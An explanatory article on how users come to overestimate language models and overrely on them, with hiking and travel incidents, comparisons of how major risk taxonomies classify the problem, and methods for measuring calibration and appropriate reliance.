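# Users Overestimating What AI Can Do: A Category of Language Model Harm

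## What it means to overestimate a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude let people use such a model through conversation. To overestimate a language model is to believe that it is more capable, or more often right, than it is. This belief does harm only when somebody acts on it. Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied the same error in people using autopilots and industrial control systems. They mostly called it overreliance, although that word properly refers to the later step of acting on the belief.

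An incident on Mount Shasta in northern California at the end of August 2026 shows most of the elements of overestimating a language model. Three novice hikers relied heavily on Gemini to learn about their route and decide what to pack. Gemini advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, according to the sheriff's statement in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). They left camp with daypacks at 3 a.m., planning on an eight-hour ascent, and reached the summit at about 7 p.m., some seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. Descending in the dark, they wandered off the route into a canyon. One of them hurt a knee in a fall, and they spent the night out until climbing rangers reached them.

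The sheriff's office called the use of Gemini a "critical misstep". Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, reported that the hikers had also overestimated their fitness and kept climbing when they should have turned back, and that they blamed the chatbot for only part of their poor planning. Neither account includes the conversation with Gemini, so it is hard to say how bad its packing advice was for the eight-hour climb they had in mind, rather than for the night they ended up spending outside. Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche center on the mountain, gave them credit for trying to prepare but said, "I think they kind of turned their brains off."

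### From belief to harm

Several steps lie between the hikers' opinion of Gemini and the injured knee, and writers on the subject often conflate them. Overestimation is the mistaken belief about what the system can do. Trust is a willingness to depend on the system because one expects good results. Reliance is what the person then does, such as packing what the chatbot listed. It becomes overreliance when the person accepts a wrong output or gives the system a task it should not have. Any harm comes after that step. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is an action, not a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts model-written code with a security hole in it, despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

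Overestimating a model does not always lead to overreliance on it. An accountant may wrongly think that a model gets nearly every tax question right and still look up each answer, because one wrong figure on a return would be worse than spending an hour checking. Someone else may overestimate the model just as much but be unwilling to depend on it, perhaps because they dislike the company that runs it.

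People also rely on systems they do not much trust. Ibrahim and colleagues write that wanting to save time and reduce workload can lead people to rely on a system, and that users with low confidence in it may still defer to it when a task needs more attention than they can spare. Travel planning seems to be an example. In *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily*, a transcript from Australia's foreign affairs department, a minister described a survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, in which one in three had used AI to plan overseas travel. The minister said they used it because it saves time, simplifies planning and helps with organising the details, and did not mention a belief that its answers are always right.

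Some of this reliance is reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a model is wrong one time in ten, that checking an answer takes ten minutes, and that an uncaught mistake wastes an hour. Skipping the check then wastes six minutes per answer on average, less than the ten minutes that checking takes. If a mistake wasted an eight-hour working day, the average loss would be 48 minutes, and checking would be well worth the time. If the user's estimate in the first case is right, they will accept a wrong answer about one time in ten, and each acceptance counts as overreliance under the usual definition. A single case of overreliance is therefore weak evidence that the user overestimated the model. Ibrahim and colleagues also report a narrower view in the literature, that overreliance is behaviour caused by excessive trust. That seems too narrow, since it leaves out the hurried user who distrusts the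 system and accepts the wrong answer anyway.

What people say about a machine can also differ from what they do with it. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine obeyed it. In an interview, the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced the power to idle. Psychologists call excessive deference to an automated system, even against other evidence, automation bias. Meyers gave Peterson a more everyday example of a visitor to Mount Shasta who pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted she had the right to because AI had told her so.

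The camper appears to have come to no harm, which is probably the usual outcome. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Peterson found no matching rise in rescues. Meyers's office was heading for an average year, and Wyoming had logged 312 search and rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025. The Wyoming count for 2026 is incomplete, and neither count separates parties that used a chatbot from those that did not. The figures show that many more people can take AI travel advice without a noticeable rise in rescues, but they do not show that the advice is safe.

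Harm that follows the use of a chatbot is not always caused by overestimation. A helicopter crew in British Columbia lifted a 16-year-old hiker off a ledge after he had planned his trip with Claude, and news stories across Canada and the United States focused on that detail. He later said he had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. To blame overestimation, we would need to know what the chatbot told him, how far he believed it, and whether he would have gone the same way without it. Reports seldom include all of this. Even *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about a man with bromide poisoning who had consulted ChatGPT, was written by physicians who never saw his conversation.

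### What a model can do, and how often

A user can be wrong about whether a model can do something at all, or about how often it does it correctly. A hiker who assumes that a chatbot has checked this morning's snow report, when it has no access to one, is wrong about ability. A hiker who has gotten several good itineraries from a chatbot and assumes the next will be as good may be wrong only about frequency, since the chatbot can plan hikes but plans some of them badly.

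These mistakes need different corrections. One true sentence ("this assistant cannot see current conditions") can correct a mistake about ability. A mistake about frequency is much harder for the person making it to notice. If a model answers 95% of some kind of question correctly, and its errors are independent, about 60% of people who test it with ten questions will see no errors. Someone who then asks it twenty questions a day will get about one wrong answer a day, probably without knowing which one.

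Both mistakes are easy to make because language models respond to nearly any request. A pocket calculator's keypad shows its limits, but a chatbot has the same text box for poems, tax law and mountaineering. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an "illusion of universal competence" that hides both the fields where a model is weak and its inconsistency within a field. Models also change, so a belief that overestimated a chatbot in 2023 may be accurate for one in 2026.

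### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

A language model's training text contains far more evidence about how to write fluently than about many particular facts. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) well across an enormous body of text. Every page of that text contains information about grammar and tone, and many pages show how a guidebook or a legal brief is usually written, but only a handful, or none, may help predict how much water three people need on a particular route. Where the model has learned a fact weakly or not at all, it still produces a next token, and the most likely tokens are those that resemble a right answer, such as a number followed by "litres". Developers reduce these errors, but do not eliminate them, by training the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, and by connecting it to search engines.

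False content that a model produces and presents with confidence is called confabulation, or more often hallucination. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, it arrives in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, which makes it difficult to detect. Among people, manner is at least some guide to knowledge, because it is hard to talk like a mountain guide for long without knowing mountains. A language model can keep up the manner indefinitely, so its manner reveals much less. (Not every bad answer is a confabulation. Some are merely out of date or leave out the thing that mattered.)

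### The error before language models

People made this mistake with far simpler programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, presented ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what the user typed as a question. If a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program returned much the same words with a question mark. Users still began to attribute understanding and motives to it. Ten years later, Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to the program could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. The tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than the program has is now called the ELIZA effect. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine. It occurs even in people who know how the program works, so explaining this to users may not prevent it.

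Weizenbaum's account may overstate how many of these users were deceived. His daughter Miriam has criticised his story about his secretary. In her view, the secretary needed an outlet for her feelings and was not being stupid. The media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin has argued that long sessions with ELIZA tend to turn into play, in which users either try to trip the program up or help it stay coherent. Users who help it stay coherent have noticed its limits and are not deceived.

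Engineers and psychologists studied the problem in people whose job was to supervise machines. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or overreliance, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They wrote that misuse can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. They named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use an automatic system, and found that these influences interact and that individuals differ so much that use is difficult to predict. Their findings are consistent with a hurried user relying on a language model without trusting it.

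*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Neither more trust nor less would have helped in both cases, so Lee and See aimed for trust that matches what the system can do. They also asked how closely trust follows differences in ability. By that measure, a user does badly if their trust in a chatbot is about right on average but equally high for cooking and for visa rules.

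Lee and See argued that trust matters most when a system is too complex for people to understand completely, as language models are for practically everyone who uses them. They also cautioned that reliance is usually a matter of degree, a point later writers sometimes omit. For example, a traveller can use a chatbot's outline of an itinerary and still phone the hotel to check the details.

### Trusting too little

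The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting or not using a system that would have helped. Ibrahim and colleagues trace it to users who overestimate their own abilities, or who distrust machines because of past errors, opaque workings or a general discomfort with automation. One form is called algorithm aversion, a term from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They had seen the model make mistakes, and they judged those mistakes more harshly than a person's.

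Those were simple forecasting models with obvious errors, so the finding may only partly apply to chatbots. People develop this kind of aversion only when they notice an error, and they often miss one in a fluent answer. The same person could easily accept a dozen small falsehoods from a chatbot and then stop using it altogether after one that hurt them.

Something like that seems to have happened to Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer who asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa for Puerto Rico. *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral* (Ata) reports that ChatGPT said no, and the airline refused to let her and her partner board. The answer was incomplete, because Spaniards can take a short holiday there without a visa but need an electronic travel authorisation. "I don't trust that anymore," Caldass said in tears at the airport. That is a sound conclusion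 about entry rules, which governments publish and travellers can look up. If she now also refuses a chatbot's help with translating a menu, she has gone from overestimating it to underestimating it. Appropriate reliance would mean following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, which is much harder than raising or lowering one's trust in it for every task.

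## Where risk taxonomies place overestimation

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a technology may do harm. Companies and governments use these lists to decide what to test for and who should deal with a problem. Most well-known lists cover the overestimation of language models, but seldom under that name. They differ in the causes they give for it and the other problems they group it with.

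### The DeepMind taxonomy

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) sets out 21 risks in six areas, and many later lists draw on it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at Google's DeepMind, finished it in the summer of 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper's fifth area, human-computer interaction harms, covers systems that people talk to. One of its three entries is titled "Anthropomorphising systems can lead to overreliance or unsafe use".

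According to the entry, people who converse with a program may come to think of it as human-like, because mainly humans communicate in natural language. From its command of language they infer other human qualities, such as a stable identity, empathy or rational reasoning, and so overestimate its competence. They then ask it for something it cannot safely provide, such as psychotherapy, or act on its output without thinking it over. This can happen even if they don't mistake the program for a person. Weidinger and colleagues cite Kim and Sundar (2012), who found that people respond more socially to more human-like chatbots even when they know they are chatbots.

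The entry illustrates the risk with an invented dialogue in which a user who feels anxious and sad asks for a therapist or a friend, and the program replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. The example fits the entry rather loosely, because the user is misled by a false statement and would be just as misled by reading it on a plain web page. A better illustration would be a program that makes no claim about its qualifications, but whose warm and fluent replies lead the user to assume that it has some.

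Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as either observed or anticipated. They marked this one as anticipated, meaning that further work had to establish how likely it was. The label partly reflects who could do research at the time. They note that specialists in human-computer interaction had limited access to powerful conversational systems and had published little about them. The label also reflects uneven standards of evidence. They counted harm from false medical or legal information as observed, citing a test in which a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 gave dangerous advice about a fictional patient. They accepted a bad output as evidence of that harm, whereas evidence of overreliance has to include what people do with the output.

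People have since followed bad advice from chatbots often enough that the label "anticipated" is out of date for overreliance itself. It may still fit the claim that people overrely because the system seems human. Nothing in news reports about the Mount Shasta hikers, for example, suggests that they thought of Gemini as anything like a person.

The same document mentions overestimation in two other places and attributes it to other causes. Under misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues write that a model which is often right may lead users to trust it too much. Later, they write that the difficulty of explaining how a model works can hide its true capabilities and lead users to overestimate them. Neither cause depends on the model seeming human, and neither has its own entry in the list of 21 risks, so someone who read only the list would conclude that anthropomorphism was the only cause.

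They also warn that people who see a chatbot as having intentions and an identity may hold it responsible for its own output and focus less on the responsibilities of the company that developed it.

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version a year later, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They again listed 21 risks in six areas, but separated observed risks from anticipated ones within each area and described the anticipated ones more briefly. Overreliance was still among the anticipated risks, so they cut its entry to a paragraph. They kept the accountability shift, dropped the therapist dialogue, and moved the point about people who know they are talking to a machine to an entry on manipulation. They also added suggested remedies for the area as a whole, including careful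 product design and filtering out a model's references to itself. Their introduction gives another explanation of overestimation, unrelated to human-likeness, which is that better output in some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation in others.

### Other ways of dividing the subject

The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023, gives overreliance its own section as the last of twelve safety challenges. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, limits, risks and safety tests. OpenAI writes that overreliance occurs when "users excessively trust and depend on the model", which may lead to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight. Because the definition requires both trust and dependence, a strict reading excludes users who distrust the model but depend on it because they are in a hurry.

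OpenAI's explanation focuses more on the model's errors than on its personality. GPT-4 made mistakes in an authoritative tone or alongside accurate details, which made them more convincing than the mistakes of earlier models. Users might stop looking for errors, supervise the model less closely than the task required, or use it in fields where they could not recognise a mistake. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and more widely used. Its account also includes the loss of skills through dependence, which can happen even if every answer is right.

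By August 2024, OpenAI had described a different sort of reliance in its system card for a later model, GPT-4o, which had a section called "Anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact*. During early tests, OpenAI had seen users write to the model in ways that might indicate they were forming a connection with it. A user who forms such a connection may still know how often the model is wrong, so lists that put attachment and overestimation under one heading combine two conditions that can occur separately.

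The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has such a heading, Human-AI Configuration, among the twelve risks in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the class of systems that includes language models. The heading covers people who treat a system as human without good reason, over-rely on it, defer to it too much or become emotionally entangled with it, and also people who avoid it without good reason. NIST explains that because the technology is complex and increasingly reliable, people may over time come to believe wrongly that its output is better than that of other sources. NIST is the only one of these bodies to give under-reliance equal standing, which is sensible because a remedy for one may make the other worse. But the name makes the guidance hard to find, since few people looking for advice about patients who believe chatbots would look under "configuration".

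Overestimation also appears in NIST's discussion of bias. People may trust a system to work equally well for every group and language when it does not. The groups it works badly for could then be worse off than if it did not exist.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) instead combines other people's lists of risks. The project, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 documents by 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) put the total at more than 1,700. The repository sorts these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", belongs to the domain of human-computer interaction. Its short definition begins "Anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems by users", which taken literally would include much sensible use. The longer description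 narrows it to trust or reliance beyond what the systems can do.

Three neighbouring subdomains cover much of the same ground:

- 3.1, false or misleading information, which may give users inaccurate beliefs and lead them into physical, emotional or material harm;
- 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy, which includes delegating key decisions to AI;
- 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, for systems that fail to perform reliably.

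Slattery and colleagues found the risk that a system may fail (7.3) in 56% of the documents, but the risk that people may expect too much of it (5.1) in only 32%. The border between 5.1 and 5.2 is also hard to draw. For example, PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MIT's records, lists *Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy* under 5.2, even though the entry concerns unjustified trust and advice on matters outside a system's expertise.

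MIT's collection of lists includes *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues. Gabriel also co-wrote both DeepMind taxonomies, and this paper again treats overreliance as a form of anthropomorphism. PromptRiskDB reproduces a passage about someone who confides in an assistant during a crisis, with no other help available, and gets false information. The passage extends the concern to anyone who trusts an inaccurate suggestion about medicine, law or money.

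The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for software developers, included overreliance as a separate item in its 2023 list of the ten main risks in language model applications. In the 2025 edition, OWASP replaced that item with misinformation and described overreliance as a related problem that makes misinformation worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses automation bias among risks to human autonomy, alongside early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking.

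| List | Name | Parent category | Stated cause | Stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Anthropomorphising systems can lead to overreliance or unsafe use | Human-computer interaction harms | Conversation makes a system seem human | Unsafe use, disappointment, loss of effective control |
| OpenAI (2023) | Overreliance | None (one of twelve safety challenges) | Convincing errors, growing trust, users' lack of expertise | Unnoticed mistakes, poor oversight, lost skills |
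| NIST (2024) | Human-AI Configuration | None (one of twelve risks) | Complex and increasingly reliable technology | Other risks become worse, people miss benefits, psychological effects |
| Slattery and colleagues (2024) | Overreliance and unsafe use | Human-computer interaction | Anthropomorphism and misplaced trust | Dependence, harm in critical situations, weaker social ties |
| Gabriel and colleagues (2024) | Overreliance | Anthropomorphism | Trust in an assistant that gives inaccurate advice | Harm from acting on that advice, especially in a crisis |
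| OWASP (2025) | No separate item | Misinformation | Users do not verify credible output | Bad decisions, security flaws, legal liability |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Automation bias | Risks to human autonomy | Too little scrutiny of AI output | Weaker critical thinking, less informed choices |

### One wrong dose

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller she can take in a day. The chatbot gives a number twice the safe maximum. She believes it, takes that many, and damages her liver.

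Weidinger and colleagues would classify this as misinformation, because both versions of their taxonomy give false information about medical dosages as an example. Their entry on anthropomorphism would also apply if the chatbot's human manner convinced her, but a doctor would be unlikely to learn that from her blood tests. OpenAI, which says its categories are not mutually exclusive, would call the number a hallucination and her acceptance of it overreliance.

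NIST would classify this case as confabulation. Its definition mentions that the false content may mislead users, so it covers nearly everything that happened. Human-AI Configuration would also apply if the user deferred to the chatbot more than she would have to another source.

Four of MIT's subdomains could apply to the case. The description of 3.1 includes a consumer harmed by misleading information about drugs. The model also performed unreliably (7.3), and she relied on it where a mistake was dangerous (5.1). If she had made a habit of leaving medical decisions to it, 5.2 would apply too.

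Gabriel and colleagues would classify this as overreliance on medical advice. OWASP would have classified the same event as overreliance in 2023 and as misinformation in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* would place her failure to question the answer under human autonomy and the wrong number under reliability.

### Harm or cause of harm

In the painkiller case, the harm is the liver damage, and the woman's belief about the chatbot helped cause it. Taxonomies often don't separate harms from their causes. Weidinger and colleagues named their area human-computer interaction "harms", but the entry's title names a belief (anthropomorphising) and a behaviour (overreliance), with no injury. NIST explains that it names some risks after their outcome and others after their source or the thing at risk, so its list was not meant to contain only harms.

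In discussing bias, NIST notes that to call something a harm, we have to presume a baseline that the AI system made worse. By that standard, the chatbot harmed the woman if she would otherwise have read the packet. But if she would otherwise have followed an internet post with the same wrong number, asking the chatbot left her no worse off, even though she overestimated it just as much.

Some of the sources support a case for counting overestimation as a harm in itself. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that causes a false belief may threaten the user's autonomy, even if nothing else goes wrong. Someone who has arranged her medical care around an adviser much less competent than she thinks has arguably lost something even before she takes any medication. This is plausible for large decisions, but by the same reasoning, wrongly believing that a chatbot writes good limericks would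 also be a harm. A list of harms that includes such cases is not much help in deciding what to fix.

Dependence is a weaker reason, because it can harm people who don't overestimate the model. OpenAI mentions lost skills, and MIT mentions emotional dependence and weaker social ties. A woman who asks an excellent model about every dose of medicine may forget how to read the packet, even though her high opinion of the model is correct.

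It therefore seems better to treat overestimation as a cause of harm. An organisation can then rank cases by their likely consequences, so that overestimating a model's ability to give drug doses ranks far above overestimating its ability to write limericks.

Sources differ on whether overestimation leads to overreliance or results from it. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, give the usual order in a passage that PromptRiskDB reproduces. Excessive trust leads to overreliance, which leads to errors of omission, such as not checking a medicine's packet, and errors of commission, such as taking the tablets despite knowing better. Microsoft (2024) reverses this order in its guidance on appropriate reliance, writing that inappropriate reliance can cause users to make incorrect assumptions about a system's accuracy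 and capabilities, sometimes during their first few interactions with it.

Overestimating a chatbot and failing to check its answers could each lead to the other in the same person. For example, a user starts using the chatbot because it is quick, notices no errors because she does not check, concludes that it is reliable, and checks even less. If the cycle starts with the belief that the chatbot is reliable, whoever describes the product to new users has the best chance of preventing it. If it starts with unchecked use, the designer of the first few sessions has a better chance, because a warning that arrives after a month of apparently perfect answers contradicts the user's experience.

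### User, model or seller

MIT's database classifies each risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other) and by intent. The coders chose "human" and "unintentional" for overreliance as Gabriel and colleagues describe it. According to PromptRiskDB, they made the same choices for IBM's entry on over- and under-reliance, although IBM lists it among the risks of a model's output. For the whole area of human-computer interaction harms in the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy, they chose "other" for both fields.

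These codes are poor evidence about blame, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without adding their own interpretation. The "human" category is also very wide. It includes the woman who decides to take the tablets, and it would include a manager who decides to advertise the chatbot as a health adviser.

NIST comes closer to blaming the user, though perhaps unintentionally. A footnote suggests grouping its twelve risks so that confabulation is a technical risk, while Human-AI Configuration falls under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", along with help in making chemical and biological weapons. The woman with the painkillers does not belong in the same category as people seeking such weapons. The label would fit if "misuse" meant overreliance, as it did for Parasuraman and Riley, but the phrase "or malicious use" suggests that NIST meant abuse. A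 hospital that adopted this grouping might refer the confabulated dose to its software supplier and the patient's belief in it to the staff who handle abuse of the system.

The woman could have prevented the injury by reading the packet, the developer by training the model to make fewer mistakes about doses, and the company that sold her the service by telling her not to use it for medicine. She saw one number in one fluent sentence and couldn't tell from it how often such numbers are wrong, whereas a developer can run thousands of dosage questions before release and count the errors.

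Weidinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a similar route. They argue that responsibility falls largely on the organisations that build language models, because few others have the access and skill to assess them. Outsiders can test commercial models much more easily than in 2021, but a person with a headache is still in no position to do so. (There is an odd gap in their analysis. When they trace risks back to points of origin such as the choice of training data, they cover the other five areas and omit human-computer interaction. Their abstract attributes those risks partly to training objectives and partly to product design.)

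OpenAI, by contrast, writes that reducing overreliance depends especially on the developers who build products on its models. Microsoft has turned that idea into a rule for its own staff. In *Types of AI harm*, part of its guidance for designers, a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails the whole review, however well it does on everything else, so a design team cannot make up for a misleading interface with a more accurate model.

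It is less certain that developers see overreliance as their problem. *AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao et al., 2025) compares the risks developers mention in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with researchers' risks in MIT's database and with real incidents. Developers concentrated on technical matters such as bias and safety, while researchers gave more attention to effects on society. Both groups gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in real incidents and arise from how people interact with AI. This suggests that in a team that thinks of risk as something inside the model, there may be nobody clearly responsible for a risk classified under human-computer interaction, though it does not show that developers ignore overestimation in particular.

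### Overlap with misinformation

OWASP's merger can reasonably be defended. In most reported cases, someone believed a false answer, and the belief would have done no damage if the answer had been right. NIST's treatment of automation bias as something that can exacerbate confabulation also supports the merger. An organisation with limited staff might well decide to work on reducing false answers and not address users' beliefs separately.

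Misinformation can still occur without overestimation, as small changes to the painkiller case show. If the woman doubts the number and checks the packet, she has received misinformation but has not overestimated the chatbot. The same is true if she knows that the chatbot gets one dose in a hundred wrong, decides to take the chance, and is unlucky.

Overestimation can cause harm without misinformation. Suppose a user told a chatbot last month that she has liver disease, and she assumes it is taking this into account when she asks about the maximum dose of a drug today. The chatbot keeps no record of earlier conversations, so it gives the correct maximum for a healthy adult. Everything it says is true, but she is still hurt. Weidinger and colleagues could classify this case as misinformation, because they include the omission of critical information. But a category that wide would cover everything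 a chatbot does not know about its users.

Different people would have to act in these cases. More accurate answers would have prevented the original injury, and those depend on the people who train the model. In the liver disease case, the answer was already accurate. A clear notice that the chatbot forgets, or a question about existing illnesses before it gives any dose, would have helped, and both are decisions for whoever designs the product. How a case is classified also affects the statistics. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, automatically sorts incidents into MIT's domains, and either version of the case could be added to its 109 misinformation incidents.

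Some also claim that greater accuracy can make the problem worse. OpenAI writes that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who get true answers in areas they know come to trust the model elsewhere. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people would rely on it more.

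This is probably right about each false answer, but it holds for total harm only if people treat the two models very differently. Suppose people ask each model a hundred questions. The better model gives one false answer, and its users accept everything, so they act on that one. The worse model gives fifty, and its users are harmed less only if they act on none of them, which in practice means checking everything or giving up on the model. Realistically, the better model would do more harm only if people asked it many more questions, or much more serious ones. They may well do so, since hardly anyone would ask about a drug dose if they expected a wrong answer half the time. An accuracy score isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. A developer would also need to know what people ask the model and how often they act on its wrong answers.

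## How overestimation and overreliance are measured

Overestimation is a belief and overreliance is a behaviour, so researchers need to measure them differently, but they sometimes cover both in one questionnaire. In the questionnaire from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rate how often the advisor was wrong, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often), which measures a belief. They also rate how likely they would be to follow the advisor in a real situation, which is a prediction of their own behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

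### Measuring belief

The most direct method is to ask users what share of a model's answers they think are right, then subtract the actual share. If Ana thinks a chatbot will get 90 of 100 questions right and it gets 80, she overestimates it by 10 percentage points. This works only if users give a percentage. A rating on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to a particular percentage, so a study that uses one can show that one group rates a model higher than another does, but not that either group overestimates it.

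An average can also hide the problem that Lee and See raised, where someone trusts a system equally on tasks it does unequally well. If the chatbot gets 94% of 50 cooking questions right and 66% of 50 visa questions, Ana's estimate of 90% is slightly too low for cooking and far too high for visas.

Asking for her confidence in each answer gives more detail. Say that Ana is 95% confident in 50 of the chatbot's answers, of which 42 are right, and 85% confident in the other 50, of which 38 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and weight each group by its size:

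$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Ana's ECE is 0.5 × |0.84 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.76 − 0.85| = 0.10, and a perfectly calibrated user would have an ECE of 0. The formula ignores the direction of the error, so somebody who underestimated the chatbot by the same amounts would also score 0.10. A study of overestimation must therefore also report the simple subtraction.

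Neither number measures how well Ana can tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, they set a confidence threshold, calculate the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above it, and plot one share against the other for every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the user had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A user who guesses scores 0.5, and one who is always more confident in right answers than in wrong ones scores 1. Ana scores 0.56, so her confidence barely helps her decide which answers to look up.

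A user can score perfectly on calibration and still be no better than chance at discrimination. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of its answers right. A user who is 80% confident in every answer has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, because she knows how often the chatbot is right but can't tell which answers to check. Another user, who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one, has a perfect AUC but an ECE of about 0.2. Researchers can also calculate both numbers from the model's internal confidence. The calibration gap is how much worse the user's ECE is than the model's, and the discrimination gap is how much worse the user's AUC is.

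### Measuring behaviour

Most experiments on reliance borrow the judge-advisor design from research on how people take advice from each other. A person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them asked for an answer both before and after the advice.

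Suppose Ana answers the 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. The chatbot is right on 48 of those 60 and on 32 of the 40 she gets wrong. Before she sees its answers, she and the chatbot agree on 56 questions (48 both right, 8 both wrong) and disagree on 44. Ben starts with the same numbers. After seeing the chatbot's answers, each adopts 24 of the 44 that differ from their own, and neither changes an answer that already matched. But Ana adopts 23 right answers and one wrong one, while Ben adopts 14 right and ten wrong.

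The agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice, is 80% for both of them. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the term, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. It is 24 out of 44, or 55%, for both.

Weight of advice extends the same idea to numerical answers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{initial answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial answer}}$$

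Suppose a hiker plans to carry two litres of water, reads a recommendation of six, and packs five. The hiker's weight of advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it in full. If we code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, each of Ana's switches has a weight of 1 and each refusal to switch has a weight of 0. Her average over the 44 disagreements is therefore 0.55, the same as her switch fraction, and Ben's average is also 0.55. The formula can't be used where the person and the chatbot already agree, because it would divide by zero.

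Ana and Ben therefore score the same on all three measures, although Ana finishes with 82 right answers and Ben with 64. A person with an agreement rate of 80% may have good or very poor judgement, because the rate does not depend on whether the advice was right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure in two parts to deal with this. Relative AI reliance covers the questions that the person first got wrong and the system got right:

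$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance covers the questions that the person first got right and the system got wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted these formulas to language models and added a ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. A person who follows right and wrong advice at the same rate scores 1. The ratio is undefined for anyone who never follows wrong advice, so it cannot score the people who resist wrong advice best.

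| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 55% | 55% |
| Average weight of advice | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Relative AI reliance | 23 of 32 (72%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Ratio of right to wrong advice followed | 8.6 | 0.53 |
| Final answers right | 82 | 64 |

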